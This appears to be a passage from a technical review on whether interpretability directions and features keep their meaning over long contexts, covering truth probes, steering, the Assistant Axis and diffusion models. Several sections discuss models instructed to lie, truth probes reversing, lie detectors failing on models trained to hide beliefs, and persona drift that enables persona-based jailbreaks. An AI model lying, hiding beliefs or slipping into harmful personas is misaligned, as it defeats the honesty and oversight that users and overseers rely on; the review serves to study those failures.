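The chakras result meets the steering half of the definition of meaning drift. However, it is one reversal in two conversations, and the ordinary variation between prompts that Hoang and Chatterjee found may be enough to explain it. The experiment also doesn't explain the reversed margins, because it uses a different direction at a different token.

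### Steering through many turns

Other studies applied steering throughout a conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive and tried to counteract the instructions with directions for honesty and compassion. They found each direction once, by fitting a logistic regression to the model's activations during good and bad replies. In the honesty test, the model had made a mistake at work and a simulated user asked about a different aspect of it in each of five turns. In the compassion test, a simulated user in distress talked to the model for ten turns.

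The researchers compared three ways of using the two directions, and all three restored honesty and compassion through to the end of the conversation. Uniform steering adds the same amount of the direction to every activation. The other two methods first measure where an activation lies along the direction and change it only if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. One moves it to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the threshold, so an activation 2 units below ends up 2 units above.

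Uniform steering produced the most repetition, both within replies and between turns, and reflection produced the least. In the compassion test, replies under uniform steering also became less coherent as the conversation went on. All the methods use the same direction, so a change in the direction's meaning can't explain why only uniform steering lost coherence. The more likely cause is that uniform steering keeps pushing activations that need no correction.

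A longer test shows why a falling score is not necessarily evidence of drift. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands or mathematical operations, in conversations of 20 turns. Contrastive Activation Addition, a common method, steers with the difference between two groups' average activations, which can include accidental features of the examples, such as their style. Their own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, computes

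v = P(μ_target − μ_all)

where μ_target is the average activation for the concept, μ_all is the average over all the concepts' means, and P keeps only the part that lies in directions where the target concept's activations spread out more than those of other concepts. For both methods, the strength of steering is a fixed share of each activation's length, so the relative push is the same in every turn.

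A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table gives averages for the first three and last three turns. RepE and PCA also add a fixed direction but find it differently, while Linear-AcT and SEA transform the activations in other ways.

| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
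| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| PCA | 9% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 9% → 4% |
| SEA | 2% → 0% | 100% → 98% | 2% → 0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No instruction or steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Xenos and colleagues describe the competing methods as drifting, but the separate results for concept expression and fluency suggest other explanations. Contrastive Activation Addition expressed the concept as often at the end of the conversation as at the start. It failed because the model got stuck repeating text. The model writes each reply using the earlier replies in its context and their stored attention vectors, which steering has already altered. With RepE, concept expression also stayed steady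 while fluency collapsed.

PCA and SEA barely worked, so their results reveal little about drift. The unsteered model expressed the concepts in only 2% of replies, so a direction that began to suppress them could hardly lower that figure. Linear-AcT lost some of its effect on the concept, but it transforms each entry of the activation separately, so it doesn't test a single direction. None of these failures is good evidence of meaning drift, and the results for the best-performing direction are evidence against it, at least for these concepts over 20 turns.

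*DIAL* (2026) reports a decline in concept expression over a conversation. Its steering module was trained to push a model towards any concept described in words. In a ten-turn test, the concept score, out of 2, fell from 1.55 in the first turn to 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the last. Harder requests later in the conversation don't explain the decline, because the requests from turns 2 to 10 scored 0.65 higher on average when each was given without the earlier turns.

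But this decline doesn't show that a fixed direction changed its effect either. The module computes a new direction at every token from the instruction, the current activation and the 16 most recent steered activations. It was trained only on single-turn conversations, so its inputs in later turns were unfamiliar. When the researchers retrained it with one to four unrelated turns before half of the requests, most of the decline disappeared. The retrained module's overall score, which also includes fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 in every turn, compared with 0.75 in the last turn for the original module.

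These results don't contradict the reversal after the chakras conversation, because steering began at different points in the tests. In the multi-turn studies, steering is active from the first reply, so a model steered towards honesty never builds up a history of lying. Lampinen and colleagues let the conversation run without steering and applied the direction only at the end, when the context was already full of false claims. For a closer comparison, researchers could let the dishonest model in the study by Herbster and colleagues lie for several turns before switching on the honesty direction.

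## Has the direction changed its meaning, or has the model changed its role?

When a probe for truth starts to score false answers above true ones, the cause could be the direction, the model or the label that researchers gave the direction. There are at least four explanations for the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found:

- Role: the direction stands for what the character now speaking would assert, and the conversation changed the character.
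- Belief: the direction stands for what the model treats as true, and the conversation changed that.
- Correlate: the direction never stood for truth, only for something that goes along with it in short prompts.
- Reuse: the direction stood for truth at first and carries different information later.

If the direction is labeled "true answer", all four cases (role, belief, correlate and reuse) count as meaning drift. In every case except reuse, a better label would have stayed correct throughout.

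The model's answers changed along with the scores, so the label "what the model now asserts" would have fit the direction both before and after the chakras conversation. The opposite-day training examples don't rule out this interpretation, because they separate truth from the expected answer only in that game. In the two main conversations, directions fitted with and without these extra examples behaved much alike. The direction fitted with them may therefore still follow what the model is about to defend.

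### Evidence for changed beliefs

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept c, such as a persona. If c′ is the absence of that concept and x is the text so far, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

On their account, steering shifts the first term on the right, and each new example in the prompt adds to the second, though by less than the one before. The probability is an S-shaped function of this sum. Moving the sum from −2 to 2 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, so evidence that builds up gradually can change behaviour abruptly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, would reply. The formula's predictions correlated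 at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data.

The "belief" in most of these experiments is about which persona the model should continue, not whether a claim about the world is true. The results therefore support the role explanation at least as well as the belief explanation.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying beliefs about particular claims. Geng and colleagues asked models for a position, let them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after debates about moral dilemmas and safety. Debaters had to defend a side, which is close to playing a role, but Grok-4 also changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts on the subject, with no side to defend. The models' choices of tools shifted too, though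 not always by the same amount. Geng and colleagues define belief by what a model says and does, and leave its internal representations to later work. Their results make the belief explanation plausible but don't show that a truth direction would follow the change.

### Did the probes ever measure truth?

The objection that truth probes don't detect truth is older than the work on conversations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b with true and false statements that contained almost no negations. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, such as that the Earth doesn't orbit the sun. That is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated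 facts only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth.

A probe's reading can thus be inverted within a single sentence, without any conversation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains that this is hard to prevent because training statements have to be settled and unambiguous, and on such statements truth coincides with other properties, such as acceptance by the scientific community. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, proposes that whether a probe generalises to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this by comparing Llama models of increasing ability.

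Other work suggests that the correlate is the model's own judgement. If so, this objection becomes the belief explanation. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied probes trained on ready-made statements to answers that models had written themselves. The scores did not always match the truth, but they predicted whether a model would retract an answer. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that such probes respond to the preceding sentences, often including ones irrelevant to whether the statement is true. Their interventions suggest that the directions also help the model draw inferences from its context. A false premise early in a conversation could therefore affect later judgements through such a direction.

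### What each explanation predicts

The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues weren't designed to separate the four explanations, but they do so in part.

| | Two-sided argument | Fictional stories | Corrective exchange | Generic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Swings with the speaker | Little change | Full return | Stable |
| Belief | Swings that shrink | Little change | Partial return | Stable |
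| Correlate | Depends on the correlate | Depends on the correlate | Depends on the correlate | Stable |
| Reuse | Swings only if the use changes with every message | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Reversed |
| Observed | Swings with the speaker | Little change | Partial return | Mostly stable |

The two-sided argument is the best evidence for the role explanation. If the model were instead weighing the arguments, each new message should matter less as the total grows. For example, if each side's total evidence grows with the square root of its number of messages, the balance after successive messages is 1, 0, 0.41, 0, 0.32, 0, so the swings shrink. The observed swings became clear only after a few turns. Lampinen and colleagues take them, together with the corrective exchange, as a sign of role-play rather than changed knowledge.

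The stories don't help to decide whether the model has changed its role or its beliefs. A model that writes a story about people inside the sun isn't speaking as someone who believes in them, and a story labelled as fiction is also poor evidence that they exist.

The partial return after the corrective exchange fits the belief explanation slightly better, since the earlier claims remain in the context and should still have some influence. But the model may also have only partly taken on the role of critic.

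The direction's stable readings on generic facts are a serious problem for the reuse explanation. If the whole direction had been reused, it should also have misclassified questions about sound in a vacuum. Reuse would have to apply to one subject at a time, and the explanation gives no reason for that. The other three explanations easily fit the stable readings. Someone who believes in chakras can still know some physics, a conversation about chakras is no evidence about sound, and a correlate should work best on questions like those in its training data.

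The correlate explanation is hard to refute because the correlate is unspecified. The direction ranked the topic questions correctly before the conversation, so whatever it measures must change in response to the conversation. An obvious candidate is what the current speaker would assert, but if the direction measures that, the correlate explanation becomes the role explanation.

### Announced roles have little effect

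*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested role-play more directly and found a different result. The study had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. It compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an aether, with false statements the character would have rejected. With a system prompt describing the character, the model identified itself as that character every time.

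The truth probe's scores shifted only slightly toward the character's beliefs. Statements the character would have believed gained 0.86 on the probe's scale compared with the rejected statements, but they stayed in the range of false statements. A separate probe distinguished the two kinds with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). A model can therefore represent what a character would endorse and what is true along separate directions, which counts against a simple version of the role explanation.

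Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, whereas in the chakras conversation Lampinen and colleagues placed answers in the model's own reply. This difference probably isn't decisive, since scoring statements in the model's turn did not change the results significantly. A more promising difference is that Darwin is explicitly presented as a role in the prompt, much as a story is presented as fiction, while nothing in the chakras conversation is labelled as a role.

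That can't be the whole explanation either. Sturgeon and colleagues also suggested characters without naming them, by putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, and the gain was smaller still, at 0.46. But the model adopted the character in only about half of its replies, and the biographical facts did not support the false statements being tested. In the chakras conversation, the model's scripted replies had made claims about the same topic as the questions. A role may reverse the reading only after the model has made claims about the subject.

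### Movement along the Assistant Axis

Models can leave their usual role without anyone asking them to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, the helpful assistant that its developers train it to be. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which gives 1,200 replies. A language model discarded replies that were out of character, and the average activation over the rest became the character's vector. The axis is

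v = average activation as the default assistant − average of the character vectors

A high value of v · x then indicates an assistant-like state. Steering the models away from the assistant end supported this interpretation, since it made them more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace, or to speak like a mystic.

Lu and colleagues next had other language models play the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. In coding and writing, activations moved slightly but stayed in the assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved much further towards the other end. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

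The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend more on the current message than on slow accumulation, much like the quick swings in the two-sided argument, although the messages themselves depend on what came before.

All of this is activation drift, in which the value along the axis changes. Lu and colleagues assume that a given value means the same thing in turn 15 as in turn 1, but they doubt that a single linear direction fully captures the persona. A low value could also reflect the emotional tone of a therapy conversation without any change of character. Nor does a low value identify the character, since an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

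One conversation with Qwen suggests that the direction can keep its meaning while the model changes its role. Qwen began in the role of a broker of insider information, with a low value on the axis, and answered unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, the value returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

Activation capping, their method for stabilising a model, provides less evidence on this point. It raises v · x to a set minimum whenever v · x falls below that value. This reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four benchmarks. But the cap was active from the start of the conversations they replayed, so this test has the same limitation as the multi-turn steering studies.

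To test this properly, researchers could interrupt long conversations at several points and ask the same questions each time, sometimes requesting the default assistant and sometimes a named character. Judges who can't see the activations would label whether each reply is assistant-like. If the same value on the axis goes with fewer assistant-like replies late in the conversation than early on, the meaning of the axis has changed. Researchers could also recompute the axis from the late replies and compare its direction with the original.

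### Experiments that could decide

Measuring the truth margin and the position on the Assistant Axis in the same conversation would show whether they move together. They might not, even if the role explanation is right, because both speakers in the two-sided argument are language models. The margin could swing while the position on the axis hardly changes.

A cleaner experiment would keep the claims about chakras the same and vary whether they come from the model, the user or a document the model reads. The belief explanation predicts a reversal in all three cases if the claims are equally persuasive, whereas the role explanation predicts one mainly when the model makes the claims itself.

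Researchers could also look for a second direction that stays accurate throughout. They would fit it on topic questions from before and after several conversations, then test it on new conversations about other subjects. Success would show that the model still separates true from false answers in a consistent way, which would be evidence against the belief explanation. The test conversations have to be new because a probe fitted and tested on the chakras conversation could learn to reverse the answers about chakras.

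Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, did something similar with instructions to lie. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they computed one truth direction from honest runs and another from lying runs. Once true and false statements had separated, the two directions were roughly parallel. In the middle layers they turned away from each other, and by the later layers they were nearly opposite. For a fixed probe along the honest direction, the average gap between true and false statements in the lying runs is

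gap = ‖d‖ cos θ

where d is the difference between the two groups' average activations in the lying runs and θ is the angle between the two directions. The gap is zero at 90° and negative beyond that, even if the groups remain as far apart as before. A fixed probe can therefore give reversed readings while the information is still there.

The same rotation occurred when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. It therefore isn't specific to lying, and may occur whenever the model has to convert an answer to another point of view. Copying the average activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones changed both the answers and the angle, which suggests that the two changes have a common cause.

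In these experiments, truth can be read accurately from the layers before the rotation. The chakras conversation seems to have no such layer, because the reversal was already present at the first layer where truth could be read. But a model has to retrieve the right answer to invert it on command, and may not need to when the earlier conversation has led it to its response. Yang and colleagues also kept only the runs in which the model followed the instruction.

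No existing detector is an obvious candidate for the second direction. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Both probes did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. The result doesn't apply directly to conversations, because training had changed these models' weights and a conversation does not, but it shows that success on prompted lies is not enough to make a detector a good candidate.

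The most direct test of the role explanation would be to look for a separate truth direction for each speaker, one for "true according to the first speaker" and another for "true according to the second". *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. In the two-sided argument, the role explanation predicts that the reading on each speaker's direction stays constant from beginning to end, while the original direction alternates between matching one and matching the other.

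## Can a feature stand for different things in different passages?

A direction for "true according to the current speaker" would have one general meaning, but the claims it picks out would change with the speaker. Some dictionary features may work similarly. Sun and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 2B that seem to stand for whatever the current passage is about. In a text about a casino, one feature is active on facts about the casino, and its partner is active on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of the two is active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

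### Features that bind to a topic

These features are dense, which Sun and colleagues define as active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features tend to come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. A feature's value can't go below zero, so a dictionary needs two features to cover both halves of a line. To find the pairs, the researchers computed a score for each feature i:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(enc_i, enc_j) · cos(dec_i, dec_j)

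Here enc and dec are a feature's encoder and decoder directions, and cos is the cosine similarity. If two features have nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions, both cosines are close to −1, so their product is close to 1. Most dense features scored above 0.9.

In the middle layers, some pairs are active over long runs of tokens, and the active member often switches when the main topic changes. The researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, five passages on which the "casino facts" feature was active and asked for an explanation. The explanations were specific when all five passages came from one text (such as the band Greta Van Fleet) and generic when they came from different texts (such as lists of related items). The researchers acknowledge that this proves little by itself, because five passages from one text have a lot in common anyway.

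They therefore tested how the features affect Gemma's output. They gave Gemma texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature in a pair was active. Gemma then continued each text without steering, with steering towards one feature, and with steering towards the other. To steer, they removed the activation's existing components along the pair's directions, then added the chosen direction at twice its earlier strength in the text. They used Gemini to classify each continuation as more like one feature's phrases, more like the other's, or unclear.

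The measure of success was the share of correct flips. A flip is a case where steering changed the verdict, and it is correct if the verdict moved towards the chosen feature. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of flips were correct, where about half would be expected if steering had no systematic effect.

The judge's verdicts also depended on where its example phrases came from. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, between 2.4% and 5.1% of verdicts were "unclear" when the phrases came from the same text, compared with between 53.1% and 79.8% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the features bind to different concepts in different contexts, but there is a more mundane explanation. A continuation of a text about a casino is probably about the casino with or without steering, so the judge can compare it much more easily with phrases from that text than with phrases about healthcare.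 Researchers could test how much of the gap this explains by repeating the comparison with features whose meanings are known to be stable.

Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that each feature has one general meaning that is hard to put into words. For example, one member of the pair might mark background information and the other events. Facts about a casino and healthcare would then be background, while a sale and a press conference would be events. Steering towards "events" in the casino text would bring up the sale, because the sale is the event in that story. The correct flips are therefore compatible with a fixed meaning. Researchers could test a label like this by checking whether it predicts which member of the pair is active in new texts.

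None of the published examples shows a feature changing meaning within one text. When the topic changes, the model switches to the other feature in the pair to track the current topic, and each feature stands for the same topic as before. The low rate of unclear verdicts also suggests that features keep their meanings, since phrases from earlier in the text still matched the steered continuation at its end.

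But a long session can contain many documents. If a model reads the casino text and then the healthcare text, the same feature might stand for the casino at first and for healthcare later. This would be meaning drift, unless a more general label fit both. A simple test would be to join two such texts in one prompt.

A feature's label doesn't show how much the feature depends on context. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* compares several features with labels about coffee. One is active on "coffee" and related words in any context. Another, with a label about drinks such as wine and coffee, depends so much on context that its label doesn't describe it.

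### Features that support an operation

A feature can also keep the same function while working on different content. Hoang and Chatterjee borrow the programming terms "value", a piece of data, and "pointer", the address where a piece of data is stored. A value-like feature is tied to the same information everywhere, such as Paris in both a geography question and a travel guide. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever content the context supplies. The vector for "first cup" in the earlier example would be pointer-like.

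They looked for pointer-like features in Gemma 2 2B using four tasks in which the prompt determines what the model has to do. In the copying task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and during the second appearance the model must produce the word that came next in the first. The other three tasks involve labels that the prompt assigns to groups of words, rules about invented categories ("every storpist is a stopin"), and translation. They selected features active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's examples, so that no feature depended on particular words. They selected value-like features using a method that finds the features needed to change a city's country in the model without changing the city's language or continent. The two selections had no features in common.

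The pointer-like features affect the answers. In one dictionary, removing the nine features selected for the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6% on average.

In the removal experiment mentioned earlier, Hoang and Chatterjee tested each feature in up to 64 contexts to see whether its effect stayed the same. For every pair of contexts, they computed the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in the scores for the next token. Here is an invented example with scores for only two words, "apple" and "car":

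| Feature removed | Change in context 1 | Change in context 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes "apple" | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Supports copying | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | 0 |
| Reverses its effect | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 |

The copying feature helps produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the other, so removing it affects the scores in unrelated ways even though its function is the same in both.

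Of the 239 pointer-like features selected across tasks and dictionaries, only three had effects in a consistent direction, and another three had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and the other 159 fitted none of the defined patterns.

Value-like features had more orderly effects, but those effects were rarely constant either. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had effects in a consistent direction, though between 14% and 36%, depending on the dictionary, had effects with some simpler structure. An inconsistent effect is therefore not enough to identify a pointer-like feature.

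Complete reversals seem rare. Only 14 value-like features, and no pointer-like ones, had effects that lay along a single line and pointed in opposite directions in different contexts. But about four in five value-like features had no clear pattern, so some of them may reverse in some contexts without meeting the criteria.

Whether a pointer-like feature changes its meaning depends on its label, as with the feature for "approved" in the payment example. When the model has to copy a different word, the label "promotes apple" becomes wrong, but "supports copying" is still right. Hoang and Chatterjee studied only one layer of one small model. They compared separate prompts and didn't follow a feature through a single text, although a long text can easily contain many different things to copy.

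*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes how a model represents a colour that something has only in a painting, in someone's memory or in a hypothetical situation. The model stores the colour together with a separate tag for the context in which it applies, and it uses the same kind of tag for all these contexts. A direction that carries such a tag could keep its general meaning throughout a text while the colour that goes with it changes.

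### Words that acquire new neighbours

Sometimes the representation of a word changes. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without changes to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether in-context learning can also change how a model represents familiar words.

They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to the word directly above, below, left or right, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited. The prompt did not include the grid, but a correct next word had to be a neighbour of the last word on the list.

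The researchers averaged the recent activations for each word and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. After enough steps, the averages formed a recognisable grid along the first two of these directions. The researchers measured the fit with

E = Σ_{i,j} A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is low when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

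This is a change in what the model represents about "apple", and it can happen without any direction changing its meaning. For example, a direction for fruit might give a high reading on "apple" at the start and a low one after a thousand steps. The later reading could well be correct, since "apple" is now the name of a place on a grid. Meaning drift would occur if the same direction began to separate words on the left of the grid from words on the right.

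A variant with the days of the week suggests that old directions can keep their meaning when a model learns a new order from context. Language models normally represent the days in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different order on a ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from that ring. With enough context, the model predicted the new neighbours well. The first two principal components of its representations still showed the calendar order, while the third and fourth showed the new one.

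However, PCA is fitted separately to each set of activations, so the first two components late in a prompt may not be the directions that carried calendar order in ordinary text. A more direct test would be to fit a probe for calendar order on ordinary text, freeze it and apply it to activations late in the prompt.

### Where the grid comes from

A simpler mechanism might explain the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) attributes both the correct predictions and the geometry to two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came next. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" at the next "apple". This is always a valid step in the random walk,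 so the model can predict correctly without a map of the grid.

Arditi tested this by removing 32 of the model's 1,024 attention heads at a time. Removing the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. Removing randomly chosen heads lowered it only to 0.85. The grid remained after the induction heads were removed, but removing the previous-token heads disrupted it.

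He suggests that the grid arises because each word's activation contains a trace of the word before it. Over many steps, the average for a word becomes roughly

h_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of i

where e_i is the word's original vector. For example, take four words A, B, C and D on a ring, with original vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The squared distance between any two of them is 2. After mixing, A becomes A + (B + D)/2 and B becomes B + (A + C)/2, and the squared distance between them is 1. The distance between A and C, which aren't neighbours, stays at 2. When Arditi applied one round of mixing to random vectors for the 16 words, PCA recovered the grid.

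On this explanation, every direction can keep its meaning throughout the walk. Some directions represent the current word and others the previous one, and the map appears when researchers average over many occurrences. Individual activations are consistent with this, since when "math" comes straight after "plane", its activation tends to lie between the averages for the two words.

Arditi points out that the explanation is incomplete, since previous-token heads are active from the beginning but the grid becomes clear only after many steps. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also concludes that copying alone doesn't explain how a model handles such a task after a long context. The components that show the grid have some effect on the model's predictions. When Park and colleagues moved an activation along the first two components to the position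 of another word, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that models do both. They alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. When the two kinds of walk were equally common, both structures appeared at once, in planes at right angles. They take this as evidence against pure copying, which they expect to produce a single blend. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an average that contains traces of a word's neighbours on both graphs might also separate into two planes. Their measure of how well the activations match the ring rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, although a closer match should have lowered it.

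Their steering experiment is more persuasive. They computed the difference between the average activations on grid walks and on ring walks, and added it to activations in new ring walks. This closed 45% of the gap between the model's preference for ring neighbours and its preference for grid neighbours. Subtracting this direction had the opposite effect, and random directions had almost none. The direction had a similar effect in contexts that weren't used to find it, so these results provide no evidence that its meaning changes.

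### Representations that the model doesn't use

Even when a word's representation has changed, the model may be unable to make much use of the new one. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert if researchers can read it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. They repeated the graph task with four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters.

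One experiment varied only where the walk appeared. When it was in the models' own reply, they reliably continued it with a valid word. When it was in the user's message and the models had to start a new reply, they struggled, although the grid was just as clear in their activations and only a few tokens separated the walk from the prediction.

In a second experiment, the models had to use the grid for a new task. After the walk, the prompt included examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and the models had to apply the rule to another word. They got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some got more than 75% right, so the rule was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy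 fell sharply on grids. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The grid was also less clear in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk, so a word's new representation can fade within a single prompt. A probe for grid position fitted on the walk might fail on the examples because the activations no longer contain the position. That failure would not be a change in the probe's meaning.

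A redefined word can still affect behaviour. Arditi cites 2025 work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning. But a new arrangement in the activations is not enough evidence that the model has adopted a new meaning.

### Longer texts share more features

If features carry the same meaning in different languages, a text and its translation should activate many of the same ones. In *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes from Anthropic, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report that this overlap increases with the length of the text. They measure overlap as Du and colleagues do, so if each version activates 20 features and 10 are common to both, the overlap is 10 out of 30 distinct features, or 0.33.

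They considered two explanations for the overlap. It might come from accidental activations or from features unrelated to the content, such as those for position in a text. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation as it reads, and this representation might be similar in both languages.

To decide between them, they compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. Sentences are about equally long at the start and end of a paragraph, so accidental activations should produce about the same overlap in both places. The last sentences usually shared more features across the two languages than the first. When they paired unrelated English and French sentences, the last ones shared fewer than the first. This drop also counts against another possible cause, that more features are active late in a text, as *Llama Scope* found, because that would increase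 the overlap between unrelated sentences too. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude that the model probably understands more later in the text, though they call this result preliminary.

The overlap measures which features are active, so it can't show whether any of them has changed meaning. A feature that binds to the topic of a passage, as those in Gemma appear to, would be active in both translations and increase the overlap, even though it could stand for something else in the next passage. Overlap is also an imperfect measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that the resulting changes in the set of active features didn't match human judgements of how much the meaning had changed.

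## Do features keep their identity across video frames and image-generation steps?

In image and video models, "time" can mean either the successive moments shown in a video's frames or the successive steps in generating one image. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture by running the same network, with fixed weights, perhaps 50 times. Each run, called a denoising step, removes some of the noise. Diffusion models and rectified flow models both work this way and differ mainly in what the network predicts. Many diffusion models predict the noise itself, while flow models predict a direction of movement from noise to image.

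A video generator's activations can vary by frame and by denoising step, so *FIS-DiT* (2026), which aims to make such generators faster, labels each activation with both. In a clip of a cup falling off a table, the first frame shows the cup on the table at every denoising step, first as a blur and later in detail, while the last frame shows it on the floor. A feature for "cup" could change its meaning between frames, between denoising steps, or both.

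### Absorption and splitting

The most direct report of features changing their meaning during denoising is *TA-SAE*, presented at ICML 2026. It describes two failures of ordinary SAEs. In temporal feature absorption, a form of meaning drift, a feature continues to reconstruct activations well while its meaning changes between denoising steps. In temporal feature splitting, a concept is handed off between features, so different features carry it at different stages.

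Suppose feature 7 is active on the outlines of horses in the early steps. If in the late steps it is active on the brown fur of any animal, that is absorption. If it stops being active and feature 12 becomes active on the horses instead, that is splitting. The standard checks on an SAE, reconstruction error and sparsity, don't detect either problem.

As a remedy, the study trains a single dictionary for all steps and learns a persistence coefficient for each feature. Training pushes persistent features to stay stable between adjacent steps and lets the others activate briefly. (Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAEs also learn such a coefficient for each feature, but for text.) On activations from block 18 of FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator, the method reduced absorption and splitting, improved "temporal semantic stability" and preserved the quality of a standard SAE.

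The abstract gives no figures and doesn't define semantic stability, so it is hard to tell how common absorption is or how much the remedy helps. The definition matters because the training favours stability. If the measure only compared a feature's activity at adjacent steps, the training would improve the new SAE's score whatever its features meant. A more convincing test would be to show judges the images on which a feature is most active at step 10 and those on which it is most active at step 40, and ask whether both sets have the same thing in common.

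Any such measure also has to account for how vague early pictures are. At step 5, a feature for a four-legged outline might be active on 100 images, of which 60 end up showing horses and 40 showing dogs. By step 40 the dogs are recognisable, and the feature might be active on only the 60 horses. The probability that an image ends up showing a horse when the feature is active has risen from 0.6 to 1, although the feature may have responded to the most horse-like shapes all along. To distinguish this from a real change of meaning, researchers would have to compare the feature with what can be inferred from the noisy picture at each step.

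Drift between denoising steps should be easier to correct than drift in a conversation. The network receives the step number as an input, and every image goes through the same schedule. If a feature reliably stood for outlines in the first ten steps and fur in the last ten, a label with two entries would describe it correctly. In a conversation, the change depends on what people say, so it follows no fixed schedule.

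### One dictionary for 50 steps

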